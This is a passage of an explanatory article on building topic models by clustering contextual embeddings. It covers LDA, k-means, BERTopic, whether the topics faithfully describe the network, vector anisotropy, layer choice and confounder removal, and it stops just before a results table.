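# Topic models of contextual embeddings: what clustering discards and whether the topics describe the network

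## Contextual embeddings, topic models and faithful descriptions

A topic model is a statistical method for finding the subjects in a collection of texts without anyone labelling the texts first. It usually presents each topic as a list of words that go together, such as "gene, dna, genetic", and it also identifies the topics in each document. Researchers use topic models to explore archives too large to read, such as decades of a newspaper or all the opinions of a court.

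Classical topic models count words and ignore their order. A newer family uses contextual embeddings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network computes for a word or a text, and it is contextual when it depends on the surrounding words. Networks tend to give similar texts nearby vectors, so a clustering algorithm can group nearby vectors, and each group serves as a topic. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, still list this approach among the popular ways to build a topic model.

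Claiming that the topics describe the distinctions a network has learned to draw is stronger than claiming that they describe what the texts are about, even though the vectors come from inside the network. The same set of topics can describe a newspaper archive well while misrepresenting the network that encoded it.

### How a transformer turns text into vectors

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different networks can split the same word differently. Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, give the example of "disillusioned", which becomes four tokens in BERT (Google, 2018) and two in GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019). They average the vectors of a word's tokens to get one vector for the whole word.

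Each token starts with a vector from a lookup table, the same one wherever the token occurs. Every layer of the network then adds something to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update, leaving out some normalisation and the encoding of position, as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}.$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens. The term $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer $L$, a language model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every word-piece in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

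A network produces one vector per token at each layer, so a word in a text has no single embedding. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a network with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector produces 13,000 vectors, including the starting ones, or about ten million numbers. Anyone who builds topics from embeddings discards most of these before clustering.

Take "metal" in two sentences:

- The foundry melts metal.
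- The band plays metal.

The lookup table gives "metal" the same starting vector in both sentences. From the first layer on, attention can mix in information from "foundry" in one sentence and from "band" in the other, and the two vectors move apart. Thompson and Mimno found the same separation when they sorted the BERT vectors of the words in 1,000 English Wikipedia articles into 500 clusters. "Metal" was a top word in one cluster with "electron" and "atomic", and in another with "rock", "jazz" and "punk".

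Whether a word's vector reflects its sense depends on where the words that clarify it are. In a decoder-only transformer, the type that most chat assistants use, attention at position $i$ reaches only positions 1 to $i$, as the equations in *From Directions to Cones* (2025) show. The sentences "Metal is what the foundry melts" and "Metal is what the band plays" both start with "Metal", so a decoder-only network gives that word the same vector in both, at every layer. Clustering those two vectors can't separate the senses. The sentences first differ in the vectors for "foundry" and "band". BERT doesn't have this limit because its attention runs in both directions.

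Many topic models need one vector for a whole document, and so they pool the token vectors. The simplest way is the mean of the last layer:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{L}.$$

An alternative is to keep only the vector at the final position, often a special end-of-text token. This makes sense in a decoder-only network, where only the final position has access to the entire text. *NV-Embed* (2024) notes that averaging can dilute the key phrases and that the final vector can depend too heavily on the end of the text. It instead adds a trained layer to do the pooling.

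Averaging loses information that matters for topics. Suppose half of a document's token vectors lie near a point $u$ and half near a point $v$. Their mean lies near $(u+v)/2$, as does the mean of a document whose token vectors all lie near that midpoint. The pooled vector alone is therefore not enough to tell a text with two subjects from a text with one subject in between.

Embedding models such as Sentence-BERT pool their token vectors into a single vector for the text as part of their computation. An ordinary language model predicts the next token from the vector at the current position and never averages the vectors over the text. If an analyst averages them, the result is the analyst's summary of the network's state, which the network does not use.

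### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The standard against which people judge newer topic models is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced. LDA involves no language network. It starts from an imaginary recipe for writing documents. There are $K$ topics, and a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary: the genetics topic gives high probability to "gene" and low probability to "opera". To write a document of $N$ words:

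1. Draw a topic mixture $\theta \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$. This is a list of $K$ shares, none negative, that add up to one.
2. For each word position $n$, draw a topic $z_n \sim \mathrm{Multinomial}(\theta)$.
3. Draw the word $w_n$ from that topic's distribution, $p(w_n \mid z_n, \beta)$, where $\beta$ is a table with one row per topic and one column per vocabulary word.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every word, while step 1 happens once per document. Multiplying the probabilities of all the draws gives

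$$p(\theta, z, w \mid \alpha, \beta) = p(\theta \mid \alpha)\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(z_n \mid \theta)\, p(w_n \mid z_n, \beta).$$

The Dirichlet distribution in step 1 has the density

$$p(\theta \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\right)}{\prod_{i=1}^{K} \Gamma(\alpha_i)}\;\theta_1^{\alpha_1 - 1}\cdots\theta_K^{\alpha_K - 1},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a smooth version of the factorial. The parameters $\alpha_i$ control how mixed documents tend to be. With every $\alpha_i$ equal to 1 all mixtures are equally likely; below 1, the density favours documents in which a few topics dominate.

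Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, illustrates the recipe with "Seeking Life's Bare (Genetic) Necessities", a *Science* article about using data analysis to work out how many genes an organism needs to survive. The article combines genetics, data analysis and evolutionary biology. Suppose their proportions are $\theta = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, in that order. In Blei's illustration, the genetics topic gives "gene" a probability of 0.04, the data topic gives "data" 0.02 and the evolution topic gives "life" 0.02. If each of these words occurs only in its own topic, the next word of the article is "gene" with probability $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$, "data" with probability 0.006 and "life" with probability 0.004.

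Fitting LDA means inferring the topics and mixtures that probably produced the words. An exact answer would require summing over every way of assigning the collection's words to topics. There are far too many to compute, so practical algorithms approximate the answer. Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 *Science* articles without giving the algorithm any subject labels. The fitted mixture for the article on genes gave noticeable weight to only a few topics, whose top words were about genetics, evolution, disease and computers.

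LDA can handle an ambiguous word, but does so differently from a transformer. Given a document's topic mixture $\theta$ and the topics $\beta$, the probability that an occurrence of word $w$ came from topic $k$ is proportional to $\theta_k \beta_{k,w}$. Suppose a music topic and a chemistry topic both give "metal" a probability of 0.01, and a concert review is 90% music and 10% chemistry. Then "metal" in that review belongs to music with probability 0.9. This probability is the same for every occurrence, even in a sentence about what the guitar strings are made of, because LDA ignores word order and uses only the document's overall mixture. Contextual embeddings can give the two occurrences different vectors, which is the main reason to use them in topic modelling. Blei and colleagues noticed this drawback of ignoring word order in a news article about arts grants, where their model assigned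 the words of "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" to several topics.

### k-means

For vectors, the simplest substitute for LDA is k-means clustering. Given a set $X$ of vectors and a number $K$ that the analyst picks in advance, the aim is to find a set $C$ of $K$ centres that minimises

$$\phi = \sum_{x \in X} \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert^2,$$

the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. Finding the true minimum is computationally intractable in general. The usual algorithm, as Arthur and Vassilvitskii, in *k-means++*, state it, settles for local improvement:

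1. Choose $K$ starting centres, normally by picking $K$ of the vectors at random.
2. Put each vector in the cluster of its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its cluster, the centroid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing.

The average is the right place for a centre because of an identity from linear algebra. For a cluster $S$ with centroid $c(S)$ and any other point $z$,

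$$\sum_{x \in S} \lVert x - z\rVert^2 = \sum_{x \in S} \lVert x - c(S)\rVert^2 + |S|\cdot\lVert c(S) - z\rVert^2,$$

so moving the centre away from the centroid can only add to the total. Neither step 2 nor step 3 ever increases $\phi$, and there are finitely many ways to divide up the vectors, so the algorithm always stops.

The algorithm can stop at a poor clustering. Suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle 10 wide and 1 high, and the algorithm must form two clusters. The best clustering pairs the two points on the left and the two on the right, with $\phi = 1$. But if the starting centres are both left-hand corners, the algorithm pairs the top points with each other and the bottom points with each other, moves the centres to the middle of the long sides, and can't improve further. This gives $\phi = 100$, and a longer rectangle can make the result arbitrarily bad. If the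 starting centres are picked at random from the four points, this happens one time in three.

Arthur and Vassilvitskii's remedy is to choose the starting centres one at a time, giving each vector a chance proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. In the rectangle, this reduces the chance of the bad start to 1 in 202. They prove that the expected $\phi$ is at most $8(\ln K + 2)$ times the best possible value, which still allows a factor of 53 for 100 clusters. On artificial data with 25 well-separated groups, the average $\phi$ over 20 runs was about 48,000 with the standard random start and 15.8 with their version. The random starts had merged groups that the algorithm could never split again. So when two subjects end up in one topic, the cause may be the starting centres rather than the texts or the network.

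### One label or a mixture

k-means replaces a vector by a single number, its cluster label. If the vectors stand for documents, every document gets exactly one topic. The *Science* article with the mixture $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ becomes $(1, 0, 0)$, a genetics article and nothing else. That is if things go well. As a blend of three subjects its pooled vector could also lie closest to the centroid of some fourth cluster that shares none of them.

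Blei and colleagues had drawn the same contrast for word counts. They compared LDA with an older model, the mixture of unigrams, in which a document picks one topic and draws all its words from it:

$$p(w) = \sum_{z} p(z)\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(w_n \mid z).$$

The mixture of unigrams differs in structure from LDA only in that it draws the topic once per document, outside the product, instead of once per word. With three topics, the possible mixtures form a triangle with a topic at each corner. The mixture of unigrams places every document at a corner, while LDA can place it anywhere in the triangle. Blei and colleagues judged the one-topic assumption often too limiting for a large collection, and LDA needs just one extra parameter.

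Clustering individual tokens is a way out. Each token still gets one label, but a document has many tokens, and the shares of their labels form a mixture:

$$\hat\theta_{k} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in the document with label } k}{\text{number of tokens in the document}}.$$

If 50 of an article's 100 content words fall in a genetics cluster, 30 in a data cluster and 20 in an evolution cluster, the mixture is again $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Thompson and Mimno cluster tokens this way and point out that the result has the same form as an intermediate state of one common LDA algorithm, which also assigns each token to exactly one topic. Clustering token embeddings therefore still allows a document to have a mixture of topics, while clustering document vectors does not.

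Token clustering can give each token only one label, but meaning, grammar and other properties all shape the token's vector. The label therefore reflects whichever of these most affects the distances between vectors. Thompson and Mimno's BERT clusters separated "land" the verb (grouped with "arrived" and "landing") from "land" the noun (grouped with "acres" and "estate"), which LDA failed to do. That separation is useful to someone interested in usage. But another of their clusters consisted of years ("1997 1996 1995" and so on), which doesn't help a reader looking for subjects.

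### The usual pipeline

Most current work that clusters embeddings follows the pattern of BERTopic, a software package that Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes. It has four steps.

1. **Embed.** A network turns each document into a vector. BERTopic uses Sentence-BERT, a family of networks whose training brings texts of similar meaning close together. The choice of network, layer and pooling settles which similarities are there to find.
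2. **Reduce.** A second algorithm, UMAP by default, squeezes the vectors into far fewer dimensions. Grootendorst's reason is that in high-dimensional space the nearest and the farthest neighbour of a point tend to be almost equally distant, which leaves a clustering algorithm little to work with.
3. **Cluster.** BERTopic uses HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and can leave stray documents out of every cluster. Other users put k-means here.
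4. **Describe.** The program joins all the documents in a cluster into one long text and picks out the words that are more typical of it than of the other clusters. These become the topic's top words.

Researchers still use this four-step pattern. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026), for instance, applies it to evaluate translations of whole documents.

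Grootendorst acknowledges two weaknesses in BERTopic. First, it treats each document as having a single topic. HDBSCAN's membership probabilities can be read as a rough mixture of topics, but the fitting does not account for documents with several topics. Second, the top words come from word counts, so any context the network captured does not directly influence them.

The pipeline doesn't use the network after step 1. The clusters depend on the network's vectors, but the top words depend only on which documents are in each cluster. Two very different networks would therefore get identical topic descriptions if they grouped the documents in the same way.

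### Describing the texts and describing the network

Thompson and Mimno give a good example of using topics to describe texts. They clustered the token vectors of about 5,300 US Supreme Court opinions from 1980 to 2019 and counted how many tokens fell in each cluster each year. Topics about labour unions and natural resources shrank over the period, while those about firearms and intellectual property grew. This is a claim about the court, so one can check it by reading the opinions, and it would still be true however BERT computed the vectors, as long as the groups were right.

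The counts do not support the claim that BERT itself treats labour law and patent law as separate subjects and uses the distinction when it predicts words. The clustering algorithm had to divide the vectors somehow, and the network may not use the resulting division. Supporting the claim would require testing whether the network's behaviour depends on the distinction.

The original LDA involved no network, so no one could claim that its topics described one. Even so, Blei and colleagues said in a footnote that "we make no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their usefulness in representing distributions over words. Later users of embeddings have often been less careful about such claims.

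Describing texts and describing the network can be very different aims, as Grootendorst's own results illustrate. He ran BERTopic with four embedding methods, including Doc2Vec, which predates transformers, and measured coherence, a score here between −1 and 1 for how strongly a topic's top words go together in text. The four scores lay between 0.149 and 0.173 on a collection of newsgroup posts and between 0.158 and 0.170 on BBC news, though Doc2Vec fell behind on Donald Trump's tweets. Grootendorst counts this stability as a strength, and it is one for describing texts. But a score that hardly changes when one swaps the network for a completely different one can hardly be evidence about the network. The topics could still differ despite similar average scores, but coherence would not reveal that.

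The terms for this distinction come from research on explaining the decisions of language systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that their field had conflated. An interpretation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its output. They had explanations of single decisions in mind, but the distinction also applies to topic models. Offering a list of topics as an account of a network amounts to claiming that the network's computation separates inputs by those topics, and the claim is faithful to the extent that the computation does so.

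Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an interpretation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the interpretation. So when readers agree that a topic's words belong together, or that its name suits the documents, this shows only that the topic is plausible. An interpretation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would misrepresent what the system relied on.

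The same thing can happen with topics. In an invented example, a company uses a network to sort customer messages into a fast queue and a normal one. An analyst clusters the network's document vectors and finds a cluster of 200 messages whose top words are "refund, invoice, charged, card". Of these messages, 190 are about billing. The analyst reports that the network recognises billing problems and treats them as urgent, and everyone who handles the messages finds this sensible.

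The form on the company's billing page puts a row of dashes above each message, and the network responds to the dashes. Deleting the dashes from a billing complaint moves its vector to another cluster and sends the message to the normal queue. A question about a lost parcel with dashes on top joins the "billing" cluster and goes to the fast queue. The top words could not show this because the analyst removed punctuation before counting words. BERTopic allows the text the network processes to differ from the text used for the word list, and Grootendorst recommends this flexibility as a convenience. The topic is 95% right as a description of the mail, but it is wrong as an explanation of the sorting, which depends on the dashes.

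The topic may still have some value as a guide to the network. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a description is, for which tasks and on which inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. They argue that any interpretation is an approximation, so it loses information by definition, and someone who looks long enough will always find an input on which it fails. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. In the invented case, the word "billing" predicts the queue quite well as long as billing complaints keep arriving through the form, but it fails when a customer sends one by email.

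## Choosing the network, the layer and the distance

Before clustering embeddings, a researcher has to choose a network to compute them, a layer to read them from, and a distance to measure how close the vectors are. Each choice can change the topics even if the texts stay the same.

### The network that computes the vectors

A common way to find topics in chatbot prompts is to encode them with a separate sentence encoder and cluster the resulting vectors. *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like language in chatbots, used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and grouped users' prompts into ten clusters with k-means. The researchers read examples and gave the clusters names such as coding, life advice and math questions. This method suits their purpose, which was to compare chatbot responses across subjects, but it can't show how a chatbot organises the prompts, because the clustering uses no vectors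 from a chatbot.

Encoding the chatbot's answers instead of the questions only partly solves this. *Delta Activations* (2025) compared ways of grouping fine-tuned versions of a language model by specialisation. One used the models' internal vectors, and another passed the text they generated through a small sentence encoder. The internal vectors gave the best-separated groups for all three model families. The encoder's vectors formed clusters for Llama (a score of 0.221) but not for Gemma (−0.053) or Qwen (0.096), because the models' answers to generic prompts did not always reveal their specialisation.

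Two sentence encoders can divide the same texts differently. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, clustered summaries of US Supreme Court cases from two sources and got two clusters with each encoder. They compared the clusters with the sources using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The index was 0.85 with the encoder E5-small, so the clusters were mostly the two sources. With MiniLM it was close to 0, so the clusters had little relation to source.

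### Three networks compared in 2020

Thompson and Mimno's study, which produced the "metal" and "land" clusters described earlier, varied the network and the layer while keeping the clustering method fixed. It used BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a version of BERT that Facebook retrained in 2019). These networks are old, but the results still show what can go wrong.

Thompson and Mimno used three collections: 1,000 Wikipedia articles (1.2 million tokens), the Supreme Court opinions (10.8 million tokens) and 100,000 Amazon reviews, split equally among books, electronics, films and CDs. They regarded Wikipedia as the best case because the networks had learned from similar text. They ran the full text through each network before dropping every word that occurred in more than a quarter of the documents or in fewer than five, so a dropped word like "the" could still influence its neighbours' vectors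 through attention. The clusters leave out the most common words, which does no harm when finding subjects but leaves a large gap in any account of how the network processes text.

For the clustering they used spherical k-means, which compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths. For vectors of length one, $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so spherical k-means is ordinary k-means with every vector and every centre scaled to length one. Thompson and Mimno took vectors from the last three layers of each network and built ten clusterings for each choice of 50, 100 and 500 clusters.

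They scored the clusters in three ways. Coherence came in two versions, one based on the collection itself (internal) and one on *New York Times* articles (external). Word entropy, $-\sum_i p(w_i \mid z)\log p(w_i \mid z)$, is low when a few words make up most of cluster $z$ and high when the cluster spreads over the vocabulary. Exclusivity,

$$\frac{p(w \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} p(w \mid z')},$$

shows whether a word belongs to one cluster or to many. If "guitar" makes up 4% of one cluster, 1% of another and none of the rest, its exclusivity in the first is 0.8. This measure guards against a model that repeats one good topic many times.

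On Wikipedia, BERT's clusters matched LDA's topics in external coherence with 50 and 100 clusters and beat them with 500. They were at least as exclusive as LDA's topics, and the choice among the three layers made little difference. LDA had better internal coherence at 500, which Thompson and Mimno suspected was due to overfitting. On the court opinions and reviews, LDA had the highest external coherence with fewer than 500 clusters. With 500, BERT and GPT-2 were clearly ahead on the opinions and about level with LDA on the reviews.

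GPT-2's final layer clustered badly, with clusters that resembled one another and mostly repeated Wikipedia's overall word frequencies. The layer before it did much better, and with 500 clusters it had higher external coherence than LDA. But GPT-2 computes its prediction from the final layer's vector, so that vector must contain whatever GPT-2 uses to choose the next word, and the clustering missed some of this information.

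RoBERTa's clusters were poor at every layer tested. With 500 clusters, between 25 and 50 contained too few distinct words to score. One consisted only of "games", "game", "another", "just" and "ago" in various spellings. The remaining tokens fell into vague clusters with word distributions close to the overall one. RoBERTa's clusters were worse than BERT's, even though RoBERTa generally does better on language-understanding tasks. Thompson and Mimno found no clear cause. They thought RoBERTa's way of splitting words was unlikely to be responsible, because GPT-2 splits them the same way.

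Poor clusters therefore don't show that a network lacks the relevant distinctions, and good clusters are not evidence that it is especially capable.

### Vectors in a narrow cone

GPT-2's final layer failed, as Thompson and Mimno had expected, because its vectors are strongly anisotropic, meaning that any two of them point in almost the same direction. Anisotropy is usually measured by the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words.

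Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the crowding comes from very few dimensions. A dimension here is one position in the vector's list of numbers. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so averaging the $i$-th term over many random pairs gives the share of the anisotropy that comes from dimension $i$. They did this with 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The transformers in the table have 768 dimensions; Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector regardless of context, has 300.

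| Network and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 28% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (final) | 0.885 | 76% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 (final) | 0.745 | 66% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% |

The order fits the cluster results. BERT clustered best, and even its most crowded layer has a lower average than GPT-2's second-to-last layer, RoBERTa's final layer or GPT-2's final layer. Crowding may therefore partly explain RoBERTa's poor clusters, though a handful of layers from two separate studies is too little evidence to be sure.

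A dimension that had the same large value everywhere would push all cosines towards 1 but leave their order mostly intact. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the order survives by removing the largest dimension and measuring how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% with one dimension removed and 23% with three removed. So a few dimensions largely determined which words counted as similar.

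Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much those dimensions matter to the networks' predictions by setting one dimension at a time to zero and measuring the change in the predicted word probabilities. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate the cosine changed the predictions very little. BERT showed a smaller mismatch between the dimensions' influence on the cosine and their influence on the predictions. Many of the dominant dimensions responded to full stops or to the first position in the input, so clusters based on raw cosines can group words by their position.

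The output step explains how a network can predict well from vectors that look nearly identical. Write a final vector as $h = m + d$, where $m$ is the average of all final vectors and $d$ is what distinguishes this one. With output matrix $W$, the word scores are

$$Wh = Wm + Wd.$$

The term $Wm$ is the same at every position, so the prediction depends on the text only through $Wd$. Multiplying by $W$ can give even a small $d$ a large effect on the prediction. The cosine doesn't use these weights, so $d$ has little effect on it when $m$ is large.

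### A small example and its correction

In a simple example, four word vectors have three dimensions each. The first two dimensions record the subject, music or chemistry, and the third, which is dominant, depends on the word's position in the text.

- $a = (1, 0, 10)$ and $b = (1, 0, 6)$ are music words.
- $c = (0, 1, 10)$ and $e = (0, 1, 6)$ are chemistry words.

All six cosines lie between 0.973 and 0.998, so the vectors occupy a narrow cone. Ordinary k-means with two clusters groups $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $e$, which separates the vectors by position and splits both subjects. The total squared distance is 2, whereas grouping by subject would give 16.

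Subtracting the average vector, $(0.5, 0.5, 8)$, removes the cone, but the third dimension still varies more than the others. The cosine between the music words $a$ and $b$ becomes −0.78, and the cosine between $a$ and the chemistry word $c$ becomes +0.78, so spherical k-means now groups by position as well.

Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred correction, standardisation, also divides each dimension by its standard deviation:

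$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The standard deviations here are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, so $a$ becomes $(1, -1, 1)$, $b$ becomes $(1, -1, -1)$ and $c$ becomes $(-1, 1, 1)$. The cosine is now $1/3$ between $a$ and $b$ and $-1/3$ between $a$ and $c$. The k-means total is 4 when grouping by subject and 8 when grouping by position, so the best k-means clustering is by subject.

On real networks, standardisation brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in every layer except the early ones of BERT. The late layers then did about as well as the middle ones, which suggests that the distance measure had caused much of their apparent decline. Subtracting only the average did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, for the same reason as in the example. Another correction removes the directions along which the vectors vary most. It also failed in GPT-2's final layer,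 and its success elsewhere depended on how many directions it removed.

Standardisation can amplify noise, which the example doesn't show. It gives every dimension the same variance, including dimensions that contain only noise. A dimension with a standard deviation of 0.01 is multiplied by 100, and enough of these can obscure differences in subject. Removing the top directions can instead discard those differences. If a collection consists of two tight, well-separated groups of texts, the direction of greatest variance is the one that separates them, and removing it merges the topics. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites two earlier studies as evidence that spreading vectors more evenly doesn't necessarily improve clustering and can conflict with keeping clusters distinct.

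For a description of the network, agreement with human ratings shows only that the corrected distances are plausible, not that they are faithful.

### Crowding in newer networks

Networks newer than those of 2019 still show crowding, but its severity varies a great deal. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found exactly one outsized dimension in each Gemma model it examined and none comparable in its Qwen and Llama models. The two results for Qwen need not conflict, because the 2026 study looked at only one selected layer and position per model. However, they show that a model's family is a poor guide to whether its vectors need correcting.

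The similarity between vectors also depends on where in the network an analyst reads them. *Lost in State Space* (2026) ran ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, through Mamba, a network that updates a running state instead of using attention. The final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, while the averages of the token outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.453.

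It takes little compute to check, before clustering, whether cosine suits an encoder. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, scoring each measure by how well it ranked pairs of sentences. The share of total variance in the most variable dimension predicted problems with cosine. Parupudi classed an encoder as crowded when this share exceeded 1%. In GPT-2 it was 41%. On the nine crowded encoders, comparing the rank order of the dimensions instead of their values raised the correlation with the correct ranking by 0.053 on average. On the other ten, no alternative gave a useful gain.

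Parupudi then removed the ten directions of greatest variance. On the crowded encoders, the cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions barely changed the advantage of the alternative measures. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions held useful information. Most of the well-spread encoders were sentence encoders trained for cosine comparison, and most of the crowded ones were plain language models. There were exceptions both ways, so measuring the variance is safer than going by the type of training.

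Crowding can also spoil principal component analysis (PCA), which many pipelines use before clustering to reduce the vectors to their directions of greatest variance. Thompson and Mimno used PCA to cut BERT and GPT-2 vectors to 100 dimensions with little effect on coherence. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested 21 language models on parallel sentences in ten languages. In some layers of Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, two directions held 98% of the variance, and randomly chosen vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. A simple classifier given only those two directions identified a token's language no better than chance, but with the remaining directions it was right 96% to 99% of the time.

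An analyst who kept 98% of the variance would therefore cluster points in a plane that contains no language information, and might conclude that the network had merged the languages. Keeping 100 directions would not help much alone, since k-means gives the other 98 almost no weight when they share 2% of the variance. Crowding did not make these models perform worse. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the most crowded by these measures and also the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages.

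### The layer

Even with a suitable distance, an intermediate layer often gives better vectors than the final one. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three networks on a standard set of embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer, often one near the middle of the network, beat the final layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%.

*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader comparison, tested 25 networks of up to 581 million parameters on 13 datasets. The best layer was in the first third of the network in 61% of runs that averaged the token vectors, but late in 67% of runs that used the vector of a special token standing for the whole text. The best layer also depended on the task and the training method, so "use the middle layer" seems too simple a rule. Always picking the best layer would have gained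 3 percentage points over the final layer across the encoder tests, a modest but useful gain.

None of those tasks was clustering, but *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) included it and found that clusters generally matched known categories better in deeper layers. The scores fluctuated from layer to layer, partly because a slight shift in the vectors can move a text to another cluster. Across all tasks, the best scores usually came from the last few layers, but not consistently from the final one. Sometimes the final layer is best. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) compared three layers of ERNIE-4.5-0.3B as input for a topic model of newsgroup posts, and the final layer matched the posts' true categories slightly better than the layer at three-quarters depth.

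Koterwa and Świtała (2025), in *Enhancing BERTopic with Intermediate Layer Representations*, tried 18 combinations of layer and pooling in BERTopic on three collections. No combination was best on all three, but on each collection at least one had higher coherence than the default, the average of the last layer. This alone is weak evidence against the default, because the best of 17 alternatives would usually score higher by chance even if all 18 combinations were equally good. The best alternative scored 0.144 against the default's 0.141 on newsgroup posts, and a more convincing 0.070 against 0.035 on United Nations speeches.

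On both of those collections, averaging the vectors from the embedding layer, before attention adds any context, worked best. Once Koterwa and Świtała removed common words such as "the" from the texts, this layer was no longer the best on any collection. Choosing a layer by coherence can therefore lead to vectors that reflect almost none of the network's computation. That is fine for someone who wants readable topics from an archive, but someone describing the network has to include the layer in the claim ("at layer 8, these texts lie close together") and can't discard a layer because its clusters are hard to read.

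### Source and language as confounders

The distances between vectors also depend on how someone put the collection together. Suppose a political scientist pools senators' tweets with summaries of bills and clusters them to find policy areas. Tweets differ from bill summaries in length, tone and vocabulary, even on the same subject. Many clusters then contain almost only tweets or almost only bill summaries, and immigration is split between a cluster of each kind.

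Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, describe the problem with a linear model of a document's embedding $X$:

$$X = B_z Z + B_c C + B_u U + \mathcal{E}.$$

$Z$ is the content of interest, $C$ the known confounders such as source or language, $U$ the unknown ones, and $\mathcal{E}$ noise. The matrices $B$ turn each of these into a contribution to the vector. The similarity of two documents is the dot product of their vectors, which multiplies out to

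$$x_0^\top x_1 = z_0^\top B_z^\top B_z z_1 + z_0^\top B_z^\top B_c c_1 + c_0^\top B_c^\top B_c c_1 + \dots$$

Only the first term compares content with content. The third makes two tweets similar because both are tweets.

To remove the confounder they use LEACE, an existing method for erasing a labelled property from vectors. It looks for the matrix $P$ that changes the vectors as little as possible,

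$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX - X\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX, C) = 0.$$

With two sources, the condition means that the tweets and the bills end up with the same average vector. No linear classifier can then tell them apart better than by always guessing the more common source. The solution has a closed form,

$$P = I - W^{+}(W\Sigma_{XC})(W\Sigma_{XC})^{+}W, \qquad W = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2},$$

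where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance of the embeddings, $\Sigma_{XC}$ their covariance with the confounder labels, and $+$ marks a pseudoinverse. Reading from the right, $W$ rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance, the middle factors pick out the directions that correlate with the confounder, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the identity matrix $I$ removes those directions. A constant shift then restores the overall average.

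Fan and colleagues tested ten encoders on US bill summaries, executive orders and newspaper articles that share a scheme of 21 policy categories. They formed 21 clusters with k-means before and after erasing the source. Besides the adjusted Rand index they report purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common category of their cluster. These are four of the encoders on bills and newspapers:

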